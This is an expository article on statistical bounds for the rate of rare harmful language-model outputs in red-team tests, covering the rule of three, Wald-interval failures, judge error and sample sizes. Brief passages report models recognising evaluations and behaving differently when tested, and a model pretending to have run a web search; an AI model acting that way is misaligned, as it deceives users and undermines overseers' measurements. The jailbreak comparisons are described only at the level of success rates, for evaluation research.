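# Bounding the rate of rare harmful outputs from red-team samples: moderate deviations and normal-approximation intervals

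## The question and the statistics it needs

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults. To red-team a language model, testers or their programs send prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, such as usable instructions for making a poison, and count how often they get one. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and cite the results as evidence that it is safe enough to use. But a test is finite and often turns up few harmful replies or none, and the developer must still estimate how often the model will produce them once the public is using it.

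Suppose a developer runs 10,000 red-team trials against a new model and sees no harmful output. The model will soon go into service and answer five million queries a day. What may the developer claim about the model's harmful outputs?

A test that produces no harmful outputs does not show that there will be none in use. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned physicians in 1983 against a similar mistake, calling a drug harmless because nobody in a small trial fell ill, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. With language models, the difference in scale between testing and use is much larger. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, so 10,000 trials is a large test. Five million queries a day, however,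 is modest traffic. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

At that scale very small probabilities matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. It produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, since some days have more than one and others have none. In the developer's case the same model would average five a day, but it would still have a 99% chance of producing no harmful outputs in the 10,000-trial test.

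### The terms, applied to the case

A *trial* is the unit that the developer counts, which here is one prompt, sent once, and its one response. It could instead be a prompt with several responses, or a whole attack campaign, and the choice affects what the developer can conclude from seeing no harmful outputs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) works through a dangerous task of four steps, with ten tests at each step and no success by the AI agent in any of them. Under the paper's assumptions, these results imply that the agent's chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps the progress it has made.

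A *failure* is a trial whose output a judge, human or automated, rates as harmful, so an attacker's success counts as a failure. The *harm rate*, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, is a failure. The way of drawing trials must be stated because p depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a different set of prompts or a stricter judge changes p even when the model stays the same. The *failure count*, S, is the number of failures in n trials. In the case, n = 10,000 and S = 0.

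The developer cannot observe p directly, but can use the data to compute a *confidence interval*, a range of values produced by a rule that has a known probability of capturing p. The developer is only concerned that p might be too high, and so needs a *one-sided upper bound*, an interval from zero to some number U. The *error level*, α, is the maximum allowed probability that the rule gives a U below p, and 1 − α is the confidence level. With α = 0.05, the developer reports a 95% upper bound.

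The rule's *coverage* is the share of tests in which U would be at least as large as the true p if the developer repeated the entire 10,000-trial test many times against the same model, with fresh prompts from the same source, and computed U each time. This share can differ from the advertised confidence level. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, estimate coverage this way, by simulating many datasets with a known true rate and counting how often each kind of interval contains it. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, call an interval valid if its coverage is at least 1 − α. The interval from 0 to 1 is always valid but gives no information about p, so a good bound must also be tight.

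The 95% describes how often the rule would produce a U above p if the test were repeated many times. People often misread it as the probability that p lies below the U from one particular test, but in this framework p is a fixed number and only the test is random.

### How many failures to expect

If the trials are independent and each has the same harm rate, S follows the binomial distribution:

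P(S = k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The fraction with the factorials counts the ways to place k failures among n trials, and the rest is the probability of each arrangement. When k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that none of the n trials fails.

When n is large and p small, a simpler formula does nearly as well. Write λ = np for the *expected count*, the number of failures to be expected in the sample. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows. To get from k failures to k + 1, one multiplies the binomial probability by (n − k)/(k + 1) · p/(1 − p), and for large n and small p this factor is close to λ/(k + 1). Starting from e^(−λ) and multiplying step by step gives the Poisson distribution:

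P(S = k) ≈ e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

For 10,000 trials and a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, the probability of observing no harmful outputs is 0.04976 under the binomial distribution and 0.04979 under the Poisson approximation.

The sample size n enters the formula only through λ, so two tests with the same expected count have practically the same distribution of failures, however much they differ in size. Getting the same evidence about a harm ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as many trials. In Kaur's figures, the chance of seeing no failures is 36.8% both for 10,000 trials at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and for 100,000 trials at 1 in 100,000.

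The expected count λ also determines the relative precision of an estimate. The observed rate S/n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). As a fraction of the true rate p, this is √((1 − p)/(np)), or roughly 1/√λ. With 10,000 trials and a harm rate of 1%, λ is 100 and the typical error is a tenth of the true rate. If the harm rate is instead 1 in 10,000, λ is 1 and the typical error is as large as the true rate.

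For the developer's test of 10,000 trials, followed by five million queries a day at the same harm rate, the numbers run as follows.

| Harm rate p | Expected count λ in the test | Chance of a clean test | Harmful outputs per day in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 5,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 5 |

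A clean test is strong evidence against the harm rate in the first row. It barely distinguishes between the rates in the last two rows, because a model with either rate would nearly always pass.

### The normal approximation

Most error bars in the evaluation of language models come from the central limit theorem, the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title. The theorem states that if n independent draws come from a distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², then √n times the difference between their average and μ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² as n grows, whatever the shape of the original distribution. If each draw is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the mean is the failure probability p and the variance is p(1 − p).

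Since p is unknown, the textbook method puts the observed rate p̂ = S/n in its place in the variance. The result is the *Wald interval*:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here z is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, the developer keeps only the plus sign and uses z = 1.645. If the test had produced 100 failures in 10,000 trials, p̂ would be 1%, the square root would be about 0.1%, and the upper bound would be a sensible 1.16%.

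With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the square root and the upper bound are also zero. Taken literally, the formula gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is exactly zero, whether there were ten trials or 10,000.

Bowyer and colleagues advise against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold is a poor guide for rare harms because, in their basic simulation, the true rate was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Very small rates hardly came up, and a few hundred trials usually produced plenty of both outcomes. Bai and Lam study tiny rates directly and find that the quantity to watch is λ = np. They use the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far off the normal approximation can be. Even if the developer knew the true variance, the theorem would guarantee only that actual coverage is within about 0.47/√(np(1 − p)) of advertised coverage. This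 limit is under 5 percentage points at λ = 100, but 47 points at λ = 1, which is too large to be useful. The real error can be much smaller than these worst-case limits, but only a larger λ shrinks the limits themselves.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

The binomial formula gives the developer a usable bound without any bell curve. Ask which harm rates would make a clean record reasonably likely, where "reasonably" means a probability of at least 5%. The largest such rate solves

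(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the harm rate after n trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher than the bound, n trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Zero failures are therefore compatible with an expected count λ of up to about 3, whatever the size of the test.

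For 10,000 trials, the rule of three gives 0.0003. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.0002995, or about one in 3,300. The approximation is less accurate in small samples, where it gives an upper limit that is too high. In one check in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on a protocol for evaluating AI systems, none of 20 components set off a false signal. The exact upper limit for that check is 0.139, while the rule gives 0.15.

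Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulatory guidance calls for it when a trial shows no case of a given side effect. For language models, Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on none of them has a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its failure rate.

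Nothing ties the method to 95%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact bound for any error level as 1 − α^(1/n), which is close to ln(1/α)/n. The numerator is 3.0 for 95% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. A much smaller risk of error thus costs the developer a bound a little over twice as high. (Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval splits the error between the two ends and gives about 3.7/n, so it pays to check which kind of bound a report contains.)

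Carter and Woolson also solve the formula for the number of trials, to help plan a study. To claim a harm rate below p₀ with confidence 1 − α, a developer needs at least ln α / ln(1 − p₀) trials, all of them clean. In their example, a pilot study of a treatment to prevent hearing loss from a cancer drug, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to put the rate below 31% with 90% confidence. Putting a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean trials.

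So the developer may claim, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 3 in 10,000 on prompts drawn the way the test prompts were. At five million queries a day, that bound allows up to 1,500 harmful outputs daily if real queries resemble the test prompts. They may well not, because ordinary users rarely try to extract poison recipes and determined attackers may know tricks that the red team did not. Kaur stresses that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not limit the harm rate under another without a further assumption linking them. Even with that assumption, the developer would need 15 million clean trials, three times the daily traffic, to lower the bound to one expected harmful output per day.

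### Further out in the tail

The rule of three applies only when there are zero failures. When there are a few, the developer needs another way to estimate how improbable so low a count would be at each candidate harm rate. This is a tail probability, and the normal approximation is least accurate in the tail. Moderate deviations theory covers deviations larger than those in the central limit theorem but smaller than those in large deviations theory, and its approximations stay accurate further into the tail. *Optimal Confidence Intervals via Moderate Deviations Theory* (Ganguly and Sutter, 2023) uses it to build intervals whose probability of error falls exponentially as the sample grows, instead of staying at a fixed α.

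Their guarantees apply as the sample size becomes large, and a developer with 10,000 trials and an expected count of 1 or 2 harmful outputs may be far from that limit. Does the theory give better bounds for rare harms than the normal approximation or the exact binomial calculation? The data may also not fit the expression (1 − p)ⁿ, which is correct only if the trials are independent and share one harm rate. What happens to the bounds when many prompts are near-copies of each other, or when an attacker picks each attempt after reading the last reply?

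## Defining the rate, the trial and the sample size before testing

The developer's bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to the rate the test measured, but "harm rate" can mean several things. Two teams can test the same model with the same prompts and report rates that differ several-fold because one counts responses and the other counts prompts, or because they use different judges. A developer who makes these choices after seeing the results may also unintentionally favour the ones that look best. It is safer to write down the rate, the source of the prompts, the judge and the number of trials before sending the first prompt.

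### Per response, per prompt, or at least once in k attempts

Suppose a small test sends each of ten prompts to a model ten times. One prompt produces five harmful responses, two others produce one each, and the other seven produce none. The same 100 responses give three different rates.

| Rate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | Share of all responses that are harmful | 7% (7 of 100) |
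| Per prompt | Share of prompts with any harmful response in the test | 30% (3 of 10) |
| At least once in three attempts | Chance that a prompt yields a failure within three tries | 15.2% |

The last figure is the probability that at least one of three responses, picked at random from a prompt's ten, is harmful, averaged over the ten prompts. For the prompt that failed five times, all three are harmless with probability 5/10 · 4/9 · 3/8, about 8.3%, so at least one is harmful with probability 91.7%. That probability is 30% for each prompt that failed once and zero for the rest. The average is 15.2%.

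A per-prompt rate is an at-least-once rate in which k, the number of attempts, is however many responses the developer happened to collect per prompt. Collecting more responses raises the rate even though the model stays the same, so the rate means little unless the developer also reports k.

The per-response rate alone also isn't enough to calculate the at-least-once rate. Let θ be the *prompt-level rate*, the probability that a new response to a fixed prompt is a failure. The per-response rate is the average of θ over prompts, and the at-least-once rate for k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. If every prompt in the example had θ = 7%, three attempts would produce at least one failure 19.6% of the time. The true figure is lower because most of the failures come from one prompt.

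Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The reported success rates on harmful requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, were 89% for a new method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

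Chouldechova and her co-authors collected 49 responses per prompt under every setting, and the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because more prompts went from almost no chance of failure to a small chance. They also sent 160 harmful prompts to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and the model failed at least once on 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many attempts, though under a different judge.

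Repeating each request can reveal more failures at ordinary settings too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests at a common default setting. A language-model judge found no failures with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one failure on half of the requests.

The right rate depends on the claim. A developer forecasting harmful outputs per day needs the per-response rate, since each query produces one response. If an attacker will generate fifty responses to the same prompt, the at-least-once rate with k = 50 is more relevant.

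Published figures often can't be converted between per-prompt and per-response rates. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the per-prompt rate between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be anything from 4 to 20.

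The choice also determines n. If the developer had sent 1,000 prompts ten times each and seen no failures, the rule of three would put the share of prompts that fail at least once in ten attempts below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The rule would not justify a per-response bound of 3/10,000, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent trials.

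### Where the prompts come from

Without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, the harm rates in testing and in real use can differ by any amount. If a model responds harmfully to every request in Zulu and to none in English, a test in English will measure a harm rate of zero at any sample size, while the rate for people who write in Zulu is 100%.

Kaur compared test prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench (400 prompts), with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on shared words, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 among themselves but only 0.057 against the real queries. A score based on a neural network's representation of each text gave nearly the same result, 0.19 against 0.055. Using both benchmarks does not help much, since they cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts.

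The benchmarks were not designed to resemble ordinary use, and this is good evidence that they do not. The developer cannot infer from it how the harm rates differ, because two sets of prompts can share few words and still produce the same rate. Kaur also points out that the real queries come from ordinary users. The benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

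The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares harm rates on the company's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, with the rates in ChatGPT conversations after release. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 0.0% of those about non-violent wrongdoing, but in actual use the two rates were close, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 responses. Test rates and rates in use also did not reliably move in the same direction from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

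Drawing the test prompts from real traffic ties the test rate more directly to the rate after release. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The forecasts from these replies were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 because the conversations came from an older model.

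That is a modest error to accept from the linking assumption, but it applies to successive models with similar users. Guessing that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model did about as well over all 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the simulation had an advantage mainly where rates had changed. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Ordinary traffic does not show how a model responds to attacks that nobody has tried yet, so a developer worried about attackers still needs a red team and a separate bound for the red team's prompts.

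Even well-chosen prompts may give the wrong rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Models are good at recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried 12 models on a broader mix of transcripts. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

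Whether models act on this ability is less clear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour and removing that reasoning could increase it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites others in which the effects were small or differed in direction between models.

If a model behaves better when tested, more trials only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Prompts from real traffic give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2 took a similar share of transcripts for tests in OpenAI's simulations as in real use. Using real prompts may not work for the most serious harms. As *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes, developers probably do not yet use models for the high-stakes tasks in such tests, so a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever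 it is given such a task.

### The judge's errors

The failure count usually comes from an automated judge, often another language model, because people cannot read every response in a large test. A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Together they determine what the developer sees:

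observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If the true harm rate is 10⁻⁵ and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 10⁻³, the observed rate is 0.000007 + 0.00099999, or about 0.001007. In a million trials, the judge flags about 1,007 outputs, of which about seven are harmful. The observed rate is about 100 times the true rate, and it would still be 0.001 if the model never produced a harmful output. With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 0.33% and too low when it is above that.

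If the developer knows both properties of the judge, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians have used this correction for medical screening since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper estimates the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate from human-labelled examples, and its interval for the corrected rate accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, uses the same formula to correct for a judge that flagged too much.

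The correction is of little use when harm is much rarer than the judge's false positives. In the example, the developer has to subtract 0.001 from 0.001007, so it must know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of one percent of its value. Estimating that rate with a standard error no larger than p would take about ten million human-labeled harmless outputs.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, run into the same problem when they test whether a failure rate is below a threshold p₀. They replace p₀ with the rate the judge would report at that threshold, which is the judge's false-positive rate plus p₀ times the difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. They then lower the result to allow for errors in estimating those two properties of the judge. Even with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 automated ones, their method has much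 less power than it would if the judge's properties were known exactly. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and the judge from the example, it could hardly ever certify a model. Nine times in ten, the judge would make no false positives on the 100 human-labelled outputs, so its false positives in the larger sample would look like real failures.

Having people review every output that the judge flags takes less work. In the million-trial example, they would read about 1,007 outputs and confirm seven as failures. The rate of confirmed failures is p × sensitivity, which does not depend on the false-positive rate, so only the harmful outputs that the judge missed still need to be accounted for.

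Suppose the review leaves no confirmed failures in n trials and the judge's sensitivity is 0.7. Each trial had a probability of 0.7p of producing a confirmed failure, so the 95% bound solves (1 − 0.7p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p ≈ 3/(0.7n) ≈ 4.3/n

For the developer's 10,000 trials the bound rises from 3 to 4.3 in 10,000. But the sensitivity is itself an estimate, and often a poor one, because harmful outputs to test the judge on are scarce. If the judge caught 14 of 20 known harmful outputs, the exact 95% lower bound on its sensitivity would be about 0.49, and the bound on p would become 6.1/n. (Each of the two bounds may be wrong 5% of the time, so this combination guarantees only 90% confidence unless the developer makes both stricter.)

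The developer can also look for missed failures by having people check some of the outputs that the judge passed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, which lets the auditor scale the findings up to the whole test. This works well for common failures, but finding rare ones requires reading many more outputs. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from the 10,000 and find no failures, they can conclude from the rule of three only that the judge missed failures in fewer than 0.3% of outputs, which is ten times the bound the developer hoped to report. Auditors can sample suspicious outputs more heavily and give each one a correspondingly smaller weight, but this helps only if the missed failures look suspicious.

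Human reviewers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a developer who treats the reviewers' labels as the truth is measuring how often the judge agrees with them, which may differ from how often the judge is right.

Current judges have false-positive rates far too high for measuring rare harms. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the GCG attack in *What Counts as Attack Success?* One of the researchers had labelled 48 responses harmful. The counts for four judges work out as follows:

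| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table is 600 times a harm rate of 10⁻⁵. Across the eight judges, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Moving the cutoff of one judge, which scored harm from 1 to 5, lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

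The reference labels came from one person, and some disagreements were about what harm means. For example, a joke news story counts as fake news under only some definitions. The developer should therefore define harm, then choose a judge that applies the definition. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

The gap can be much wider than in Wan's comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model with detailed instructions. Many replies only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker.

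*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did little better than chance on outputs from attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. People labelled only outputs that a first judge had already flagged, so the study left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily and could not measure how much harm the first judge missed.

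Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging, because a single one is enough to count a prompt as a failure. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flags each harmless response with an independent probability of 1% has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses to a prompt. Error rates also vary with the model and the attack, so a judge's published error rates may not apply. The developer should measure the judge's error rates on outputs from its own test.

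### How many trials

Under the rule of three, 3/p clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of p with 95% confidence. Kaur instead asks how far a clean test should shift one's belief between an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1 (for example, 0.5).

The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For n independent trials without a failure it is

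Λ₀ = (1 − p)ⁿ / (1 − rp)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

To update, one multiplies the prior odds that the rate is elevated by Λ₀. If someone thinks the two rates equally likely and Λ₀ is 0.1, the odds afterwards are ten to one in favour of the acceptable rate. Requiring Λ₀ to be no larger than some value τ gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

τ depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is L times as bad, release is worthwhile only if the odds that the rate is elevated are at most 1/L, so τ must be 1/L divided by the prior odds. With even prior odds and L = 100, τ is 0.01. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 are as follows.

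| What a clean test should achieve | p = 10⁻² | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out p with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The developer's 10,000 clean trials shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 150 when comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate. The factor is 1.65 when comparing 1 in 10,000 with half that rate, and only 1.05 at 1 in 100,000, where the trials provide almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

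Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest shift in the odds that a single result could produce within a given budget. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, even a test with no harmful outputs cannot shift the odds by a factor of two for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. However, the ceiling depends on the test, because prompts that elicit the harm more often from an unsafe model than from a safe one give more evidence per trial.

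A test with exactly one failure has a different likelihood ratio. One failure is 1/r times as probable under the elevated rate, and the other n − 1 trials are clean, so

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

With r = 0.5, the failure doubles the odds of the elevated rate, while the clean trials lower them by an amount that depends on λ, the expected count under the elevated rate. When λ is below about 0.69, one failure is stronger evidence for the elevated rate than a clean test would have been for the acceptable rate. That corresponds to harm rates below 1.33 in 1,000 for AdvBench's 520 prompts, and below about 7 in 100,000 for 10,000 trials. At λ of about 1.4, a single failure is no evidence either way. Above that, it favours the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate would have produced more failures.

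For very rare harms, one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean trials can disprove this.

Kaur used the same arithmetic to audit eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven are large enough that zero failures would rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. None is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1%, and a model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time.

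Comparing two models is harder still. If one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, the suites would have between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. The audit is generous in including two suites that don't measure how often a model produces harmful text. The largest suite, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that check whether a model refuses too much.

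Developers usually test for many kinds of harm at once, so each bound needs a smaller error level α. If a developer reports ten 95% bounds and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall chance at or below 5%, the developer can divide 0.05 by the number of categories, which gives α = 0.005 for each of the ten bounds. This works whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability that at least one bound fails cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

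If the test finds no harmful outputs, the numerator of each bound then rises from 3.0 to 5.3 for ten categories, or to 7.6 for 100. The increase is small if all 10,000 trials can reveal every kind of harm. If the developer must instead split them into 1,000 for each of ten categories, each bound becomes 5.3/1,000, or 0.53%, almost 18 times the original 0.03%.

Williams and colleagues split α in this way when they set out to show that GPT-5.4 had no common misbehaviour of a kind not yet on their list. They allowed for up to ten new types at an overall α of 0.05, or 0.005 per type, and assumed that their audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A type with an expected count of 20 has a probability of only 0.005 of appearing fewer than ten times, so they could rule out rates above 20/700,000, or about 2.9 in 100,000. Without the split, the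 expected count needed would have been 15.7. The figure of 20 is much higher than the 3 in the rule of three mostly because of the assumption about the audit. If the search had caught every case, an expected count of 5.3 would have been enough at the same α.

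## Why normal-approximation intervals fail when few failures are expected

The developer needs to turn the failure count S into an upper bound on the failure rate. The Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = S/n, works well when a test produces hundreds of failures. With few or no failures, the interval can have zero width, include negative rates, and miss the true rate far too often.

### Zero width, impossible limits and low coverage

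Like the Wald interval, the bootstrap interval shrinks to zero width after a clean test. The bootstrap builds an interval by drawing new samples from the observed data, and every sample drawn from clean data is clean. Bowyer and colleagues saw both kinds of interval collapse to zero width on a mathematics test of 15 questions.

A few failures cause a different problem. If the developer sees one failure in 10,000 trials, the two-sided 95% Wald interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 in 10,000. A rate cannot be negative, and the one failure proves that this rate is not zero either. The lower limit is negative whenever S is smaller than 1.96√S, which means for one, two or three failures. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the negative values but leaves the upper limit too low. The exact binomial interval for one failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so it extends much further above the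 observed rate than below it, which the Wald interval cannot do because it is symmetric.

Low coverage matters most to the developer, who needs a bound that is rarely below the true rate. The Poisson distribution gives the coverage of the one-sided 95% Wald bound in a few lines. For a small rate, 1 − p̂ is close to 1, so multiplying the bound by n gives a bound on the expected count:

nU ≈ S + 1.645√S

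If a test produces k failures, the one-sided 95% normal-approximation upper bound on the expected number of failures, λ, is k + 1.645√k. This is 0 for no failures, 2.65 for one, 4.33 for two, 5.85 for three, 7.29 for four, 8.68 for five and 10.03 for six. The bound is wrong whenever it is below the true λ.

- If λ = 1, only S = 0 gives a bound that is too low. The probability of that is e⁻¹, or 36.8%, so the coverage is 63.2%.
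- If λ = 3, both S = 0 and S = 1 give bounds that are too low. Their combined probability is e⁻³(1 + 3), or 19.9%, so the coverage is 80.1%.
- If λ = 10, the bound is too low for any count up to five. The probability of such a count is 6.7%, so the coverage is 93.3%.

The coverage at λ = 10 is misleadingly high because six failures give a bound of 10.03, just above the true value. At λ = 10.04, six failures would no longer be enough, and coverage would fall to about 87%. Coverage drops like this each time λ passes the bound for some number of failures, then climbs until the next drop. As λ passes 2.65, the bound for one failure, coverage drops from 92.9% to 74.1%. The drops get smaller as λ grows, but a rule of thumb such as "at least five expected failures" does not avoid them, since coverage at λ = 5 is 87.5%.

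The bound does so badly because its two errors occur together. When a test happens to produce fewer failures than expected, p̂ and the standard error estimated from it are both too low, so the developer adds too small a margin when a larger one is needed.

### The Berry–Esseen bound and its circularity

The Berry–Esseen limit on the normal approximation's error follows from a general formula. For an average of n independent draws, the approximate and true probabilities differ by at most Cρ/(σ³√n). Here σ² is the variance of one draw, ρ is the average cubed distance of a draw from the mean, and C is a constant of about 0.4748. For a draw that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, σ² = p(1 − p) and ρ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p + 2p²). The last factor is never more than 1, so

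error ≤ C / √(np(1 − p))

To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, np(1 − p) would have to be about 2,250. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 22.5 million trials.

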